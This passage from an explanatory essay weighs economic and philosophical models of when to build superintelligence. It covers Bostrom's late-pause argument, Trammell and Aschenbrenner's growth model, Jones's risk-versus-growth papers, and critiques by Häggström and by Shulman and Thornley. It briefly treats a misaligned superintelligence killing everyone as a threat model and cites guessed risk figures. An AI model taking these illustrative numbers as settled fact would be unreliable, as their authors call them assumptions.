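| Double | Speed of development squared | 0.8% | 25 | 81.9% |

If each new AI system carries its own fixed chance of disaster, building the same systems sooner doesn't change the total risk. The total rises if developers build them too fast to learn from one before starting the next. The transition risk from AI therefore fits the last two rows better than the second.

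Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might eventually fall. As people get richer, giving up some consumption for safety hurts them less, and they have more to protect. Risk could therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2020) had already used this to argue that we may be living in a "time of perils", rich enough to build dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on controlling them. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but shorten the dangerous period.

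The mechanism depends on safety policy responding to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures instead improve on a fixed timetable while technology speeds up, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. If AI safety research and regulation can't speed up along with AI, this example fits AI better than their main result does. Their main result also concerns an acceleration of all technology together, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safe.

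The 2019 online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* contains further objections to the early version. One participant suggested that the hazard might drop close to zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That seems too hopeful about existing dangers such as nuclear weapons. A more serious objection is that countries may build dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. If so, wealth alone won't bring the hazard down.

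In a revised version from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, then beyond some speed, going faster adds to total risk. The paper is therefore a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing a particular technology whose main risk comes from its introduction.

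### What could change during a delay

A delay helps only if researchers use it to make AI safer, and they may learn more at some stages than at others. In the simplest model, by contrast, safety improves just because time passes. Until advanced AI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems that may work differently. Bostrom expects very fast progress for perhaps weeks or months once they can study the real system, then fairly fast progress for about a year before it slows down.

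On this view, a pause just before launch is worth far more than a pause of the same length today. If the transition risk is 10 per cent and research removes it at a rate of 5 per cent a year, a one-year pause lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. At a rate of 50 per cent a year, it lowers the risk by almost 4 points. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment. He expects the best pause to last months or a few years in many cases.

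A late pause also lets test results affect the decision. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test the system repeatedly, launch sooner if it keeps passing, and wait longer if it fails. The tests in this model are good at spotting a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. If the acceptable risk is 2 per cent, passing such tests would not be enough to justify a launch.

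An AI system can be dangerous before launch, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so rushing to build one in order to study it brings part of the risk forward. Kalra and Groves expected self-driving cars to improve mainly through wide use, which poses a milder version of the same problem because a bad crash doesn't prevent anyone from fixing the next car.

**The background hazard could rise.** Bostrom warns that systems just short of full superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, supply swarms of armed drones or raise international tensions enough to start a war. The biosecurity experts' median forecast for large epidemics rose fivefold in one scenario. If the whole background hazard also rose fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the best delay in the simplest model would fall from 33 years to two.

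This supports a short pause once dangerous systems are widely available. It can also support pausing before then, because people could avoid the increase in risk by not building those systems yet. The timing of a pause therefore matters as much as its length, and both considerations weigh against Bostrom's advice to hurry through the early stages.

Delaying advanced AI could raise the total risk if a less careful developer evades the pause. Suppose careful developers face a transition risk of 10 per cent today and could cut it to 6 per cent by waiting ten years. If they wait, a careless rival with a 30 per cent risk might launch first. Leaving aside the background hazard, the delay increases the total risk if the chance of the rival launching first is more than one in six.

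Bostrom compares three ways of arranging a pause. The leading developer could use its lead for extra safety work. This would need no new regulator, but the pause would end when a competitor caught up, and he thinks current leads are only a few months long. A government could impose a moratorium, which could last longer but might exempt the armed forces and push development into secret military projects. An international ban, if enforced, would leave fewer places to continue the work, but it might become permanent or require oppressive surveillance.

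Computers could also keep improving during a pause. McAleese worries that cheap, powerful hardware would allow many small groups to build a superintelligence, including groups that couldn't afford a safety team. Progress might be more sudden after a pause than without one. A pause that covered advanced chips as well as AI models would reduce this problem, but it would be harder to negotiate.

### The cases for speed and for delay

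People can favour developing advanced AI quickly without believing that it is safe. They may think that other dangers are growing, that a safe superintelligence could remove most of them, and that another decade of research on weaker systems would teach us little. They may also worry about who would build superintelligence first if careful developers slowed down. According to *AI acceleration*, a commentary on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, Aschenbrenner is particularly concerned about China gaining superintelligence first and about lasting authoritarian control. Permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe, so estimates of the total risk should include it.

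The weakness of this case is that most of its benefits depend on the first superintelligence being safe. A democracy that builds a system it can't control doesn't gain protection from a dictatorship. Racing can also create the danger that each side gives as its reason for racing. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that standard investment theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are both accelerating while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their behavior as a contest to move first.

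One argument for delay is that, by Ord's figures, a year of delay lowers the chance of survival by less than 0.04 percentage points, so research in that year would have to reduce the risk only slightly to make up for it. A delay can also end early if new evidence shows that it is unnecessary, but extinction is permanent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even several years in which protective technologies moved ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

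Some people want to go much further. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since proposed a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if people built it with anything like today's methods. With a starting risk of 95 per cent, safety progress of 5 per cent a year and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent, the optimal delay in the simplest model is about 78 years. An indefinite ban makes sense in the model only if safety research makes almost no progress or other measures bring the background hazard close to zero.

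The weakness of the case for delay is political. The model compares a well-run pause with an immediate launch, but governments might instead end up with a pause that some developers evade, a ban that exempts the military, or a pause so early that people lose patience before it would be useful. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) summarizes Bostrom's view that a late pause might make sense, "but it's risky".

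Pausing too early or too late could do harm, but measures such as air filtration, DNA screening and arms control help in either case. In the simplest model, if they cut the background hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, the best delay would lengthen from 33 to 46 years and the chance of survival would rise from 94.9 to 96.7 per cent.

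## Should deaths from disease and ageing count as risks that AI would reduce?

Deaths from disease and ageing belong in the comparison if advanced AI would prevent them. Counting them can make even a very high risk of extinction look acceptable, because about 170,000 people die every day. But that result depends on how much longer people would live and on leaving out future generations. The argument is also weaker if safer tools could deliver much of the same medical progress.

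### Humanity as a heart patient

Bostrom rejects the comparison some writers make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone alive today will eventually die of something. He compares it instead to heart surgery for a patient who can expect to live only several more months without the operation, but would gain many years of better health if it succeeded. He argues that a safe superintelligence could similarly extend lives by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

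Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count people who might be born later, and he leaves that analysis for future work. In his calculations, the only loss from human extinction is therefore the remaining years of life of about 8 billion people.

His first model assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone whose yearly chance of dying stayed at about 0.07 per cent, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

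(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which gives *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If people would live only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Another assumption in the model is that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing. If there were only a 10 per cent chance of that, and people otherwise kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, the limit would be about 25 per cent. On this reasoning, even someone who doubts the cure could accept a high risk, because the possible gain in life expectancy is so large.

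### Launching later

The figure of 97 per cent compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is risky too, because a person who can expect to live another 40 years has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. The model of civilisation's survival in the previous section used a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, so counting individual deaths makes the risk from each year of delay 25 times as high.

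If the starting risk is 10 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to wait 33 years in the survival model but to launch immediately in Bostrom's. Immediate launch remains best in Bostrom's model at any starting risk below about 32 per cent. At today's rate, about 2 billion people would die during the 33-year wait. The wait would cut the AI risk from 10 to about 2 per cent, saving about 650 million of the people alive today on average. Waiting would therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented, if only existing people count and superintelligence would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths.

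Bostrom then adds other features to the model. The table uses his formulas to show how high a risk people should accept if the only alternative is never to launch, and how long they should wait if the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of it a year.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after success | 97% | 9 years |
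| 60 years of life after success | 33% | 30 years |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 15 years |
| The same, with life after success twice as good | 72% | 6 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 61% | 9 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits that come later. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as one today, so the distant centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing. This more than halves the acceptable risk. A better quality of life after launch raises the acceptable risk again, because that benefit starts as soon as the launch succeeds. If life after success is good enough, discounting even becomes a reason to launch earlier, since people who discount later benefits would rather not wait.

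Bostrom's model includes risk aversion because few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He takes his moderate value for risk aversion from studies of how people value length of life. This value makes the model more cautious but still allows a risk of 61 per cent.

His advice to hurry at first and then pause briefly depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year, a system with a 20 per cent risk is worth launching immediately. If research removes half of the risk each year, the launch is worth delaying for about two and a half years, until the risk falls to about 3 per cent. He expects such fast progress only just before launch, so a pause then prevents more deaths than it causes, until progress slows.

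The safety tests in his model can shorten or lengthen the pause, but a few passes are weak evidence that a system is safe. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year that people use it. He says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff. A journal published a version of the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

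Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent that another year of growth would add. If the risk were 2 per cent, the equivalent loss would be 12 per cent and nobody should switch the AI on.

As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

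| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With a value of 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. With a value of 2, each doubling adds less than the one before, and there is a limit to how good money can make life. In Jones's model, a year of average American life today is worth 6 units and a year of infinite wealth is worth 7, so even infinite wealth could justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 1 in 7.

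This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones finds that large risks can become acceptable if AI also reduces mortality, because better medicine adds years of life and extinction takes them away. For example, if success raised people's remaining life from 40 to 80 years and brought no extra money, a risk of 50 per cent would be acceptable under Bostrom's first formula.

Jones's 33 per cent is the total risk people run if they stop using the AI at the best time, while Bostrom's 97 per cent is the most risk they could accept before they would be better off without it. But Bostrom's figure differs from Jones's more cautious results mainly because, in Bostrom's first model, the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the tenth. In Jones's cautious cases, extra wealth counts for much less once people are already rich.

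Jones's simple model doesn't allow AI to become safer during a pause. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's work to include pauses. Houlden found an error in the code in 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### How much is it worth spending on safety?

Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. It starts from the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

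How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In the main example, the extinction risk over the next ten years is 1 per cent, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of what can be removed. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

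Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of output a year, although in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing makes sense when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. For example, if the extinction risk were 0.1 per cent and the other assumptions stayed the same, even the first dollar would not be worth spending.

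For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of output during the Covid pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. That makes large spending on AI safety less surprising, but it doesn't show that the spending would reduce the risk, and his assumption about its effectiveness is a guess. If spending a year's output removed only a fifth of the removable risk, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8 to 7.2 per cent of output.

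The first paper can recommend accepting a large risk from AI, and the second can recommend spending heavily to reduce a small one, without contradicting each other. The first compares the risk with the benefits of AI, and the second compares it with the cost of making AI safer. Similarly, a patient who would accept a dangerous operation for its benefits should still pay for a better surgeon to reduce the danger.

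### Where the surgery analogy fails

A driverless taxi prevents the crashes a human driver would have had on the same trip, but superintelligence would not replace an activity that causes ageing. It would prevent deaths only if it discovered effective treatments and people received them, so Bostrom is weighing a treatment against a disease. This is a reasonable way to judge a technology, but it requires evidence that the treatment works.

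Surgeons can tell a heart patient how often the operation has succeeded, but nobody has launched a superintelligence, so both the chance of dying and the benefit of success are guesses.

Bostrom's models also include only two outcomes, death for everyone or a long and healthy life. His critics have pointed out that a few powerful people could control superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude, which might be worse than death. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

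A heart patient consents to an operation that risks only their own life, but a failed AI launch could kill people who had refused the risk, including those who expected to live for many more decades.

Bostrom recognises that people would prefer different launch dates. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk, someone with 10 years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. He argues that giving priority to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and can't wait as long. A young person could fairly object to dying for their benefit. An automated car that saves passengers by endangering pedestrians raises the same kind of problem.

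The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A majority could still impose the risk on a minority, and voters would have to decide while experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. Refusing to build superintelligence also decides for other people, including dying patients who would gladly take the chance. Häggström's proposal doesn't remove these conflicts, but it would stop a few company leaders from settling them alone.

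### Future generations and what people want besides years of life

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work argued that preventing extinction matters enormously because so many people could live in the future. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to first publish the case that considers only existing people, since politicians and company leaders may use it to justify rushing.

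In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies. He also points out that he analysed the impersonal view in earlier papers. These are good reasons to do the calculation, but they don't justify basing policy on it alone.

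Including future generations mainly changes how much is lost by waiting. Ordinary deaths during a delay are a terrible loss to the people who die, but unlike extinction, they don't stop later generations from being born. On an impersonal view, the relevant background hazard is therefore much closer to the 0.1 per cent in the survival model than to Bostrom's 2.5 per cent, and decades of delay can be worthwhile.

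Some critics argue that the calculation misrepresents what existing people want, too. Many parents want their children to outlive them, and many people want humanity to continue even if they won't be there to see it. Others dislike radically longer lives or want to live in a world they understand. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying soon in return for living to 1,000.

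Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. An old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may prefer an earlier one for the grandparent's sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This covers concern for living relatives but not a wish for humanity to survive. In reply to critics, he agrees that people have such wishes but argues that governments care much more about their present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future.

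In surveys, people's views on extinction seem to depend on how researchers ask about it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a study in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they also asked people to imagine a much better future. These answers are evidence that people don't care only about their own remaining years, though they don't show how much risk people would accept for a longer life.

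### Could narrower medical AI provide the same benefit?

Other critics say Bostrom pays too little attention to medical progress that could happen without superintelligence. An AI system built to design drugs or study ageing might provide part of the benefit with much less danger.

Suppose such tools and ordinary research raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years. In Bostrom's first model, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 86 per cent, because 200 years is still much less than the 1,400 the model assumes people could live with superintelligence. But in the example with a 50 per cent starting risk, the best delay would rise from 9 to 37 years, because far fewer people would die while waiting.

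Bostrom accepts this point. He writes that launching superintelligence in 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. He has also told critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay. But he thinks progress has been slow so far, and that new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. AI systems short of superintelligence might speed up this progress, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late.

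Nobody has shown that narrow tools can greatly slow ageing or that superintelligence can cure it. If the purpose is to save people alive now, funding medical research and narrow tools is an obvious first step that doesn't require risking human extinction.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

Shulman and Thornley also start from the interests of people alive today, but ask how much governments should spend to prevent catastrophes. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his estimate of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war this century. This gives a 17 per cent chance over 100 years of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

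They propose a package of measures that includes AI safety research, vaccine development, disease monitoring and steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, they calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

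0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. The $7 million value per life is the lowest the Department of Transportation uses, and the calculation excludes benefits to people in other countries. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if future generations didn't matter.

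The weakest figure is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points, roughly a thirtieth of the estimated risk. If the true risk were 30 times smaller, the package would have to prevent almost every such catastrophe to be worth $400 billion.

Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should treat the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly important, as some advocates for future generations would like. Doing so could justify imposing huge costs on people today for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of technologies that would extend their lives. Shulman and Thornley think most voters would reject such a policy, whereas under ordinary cost-benefit analysis people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.
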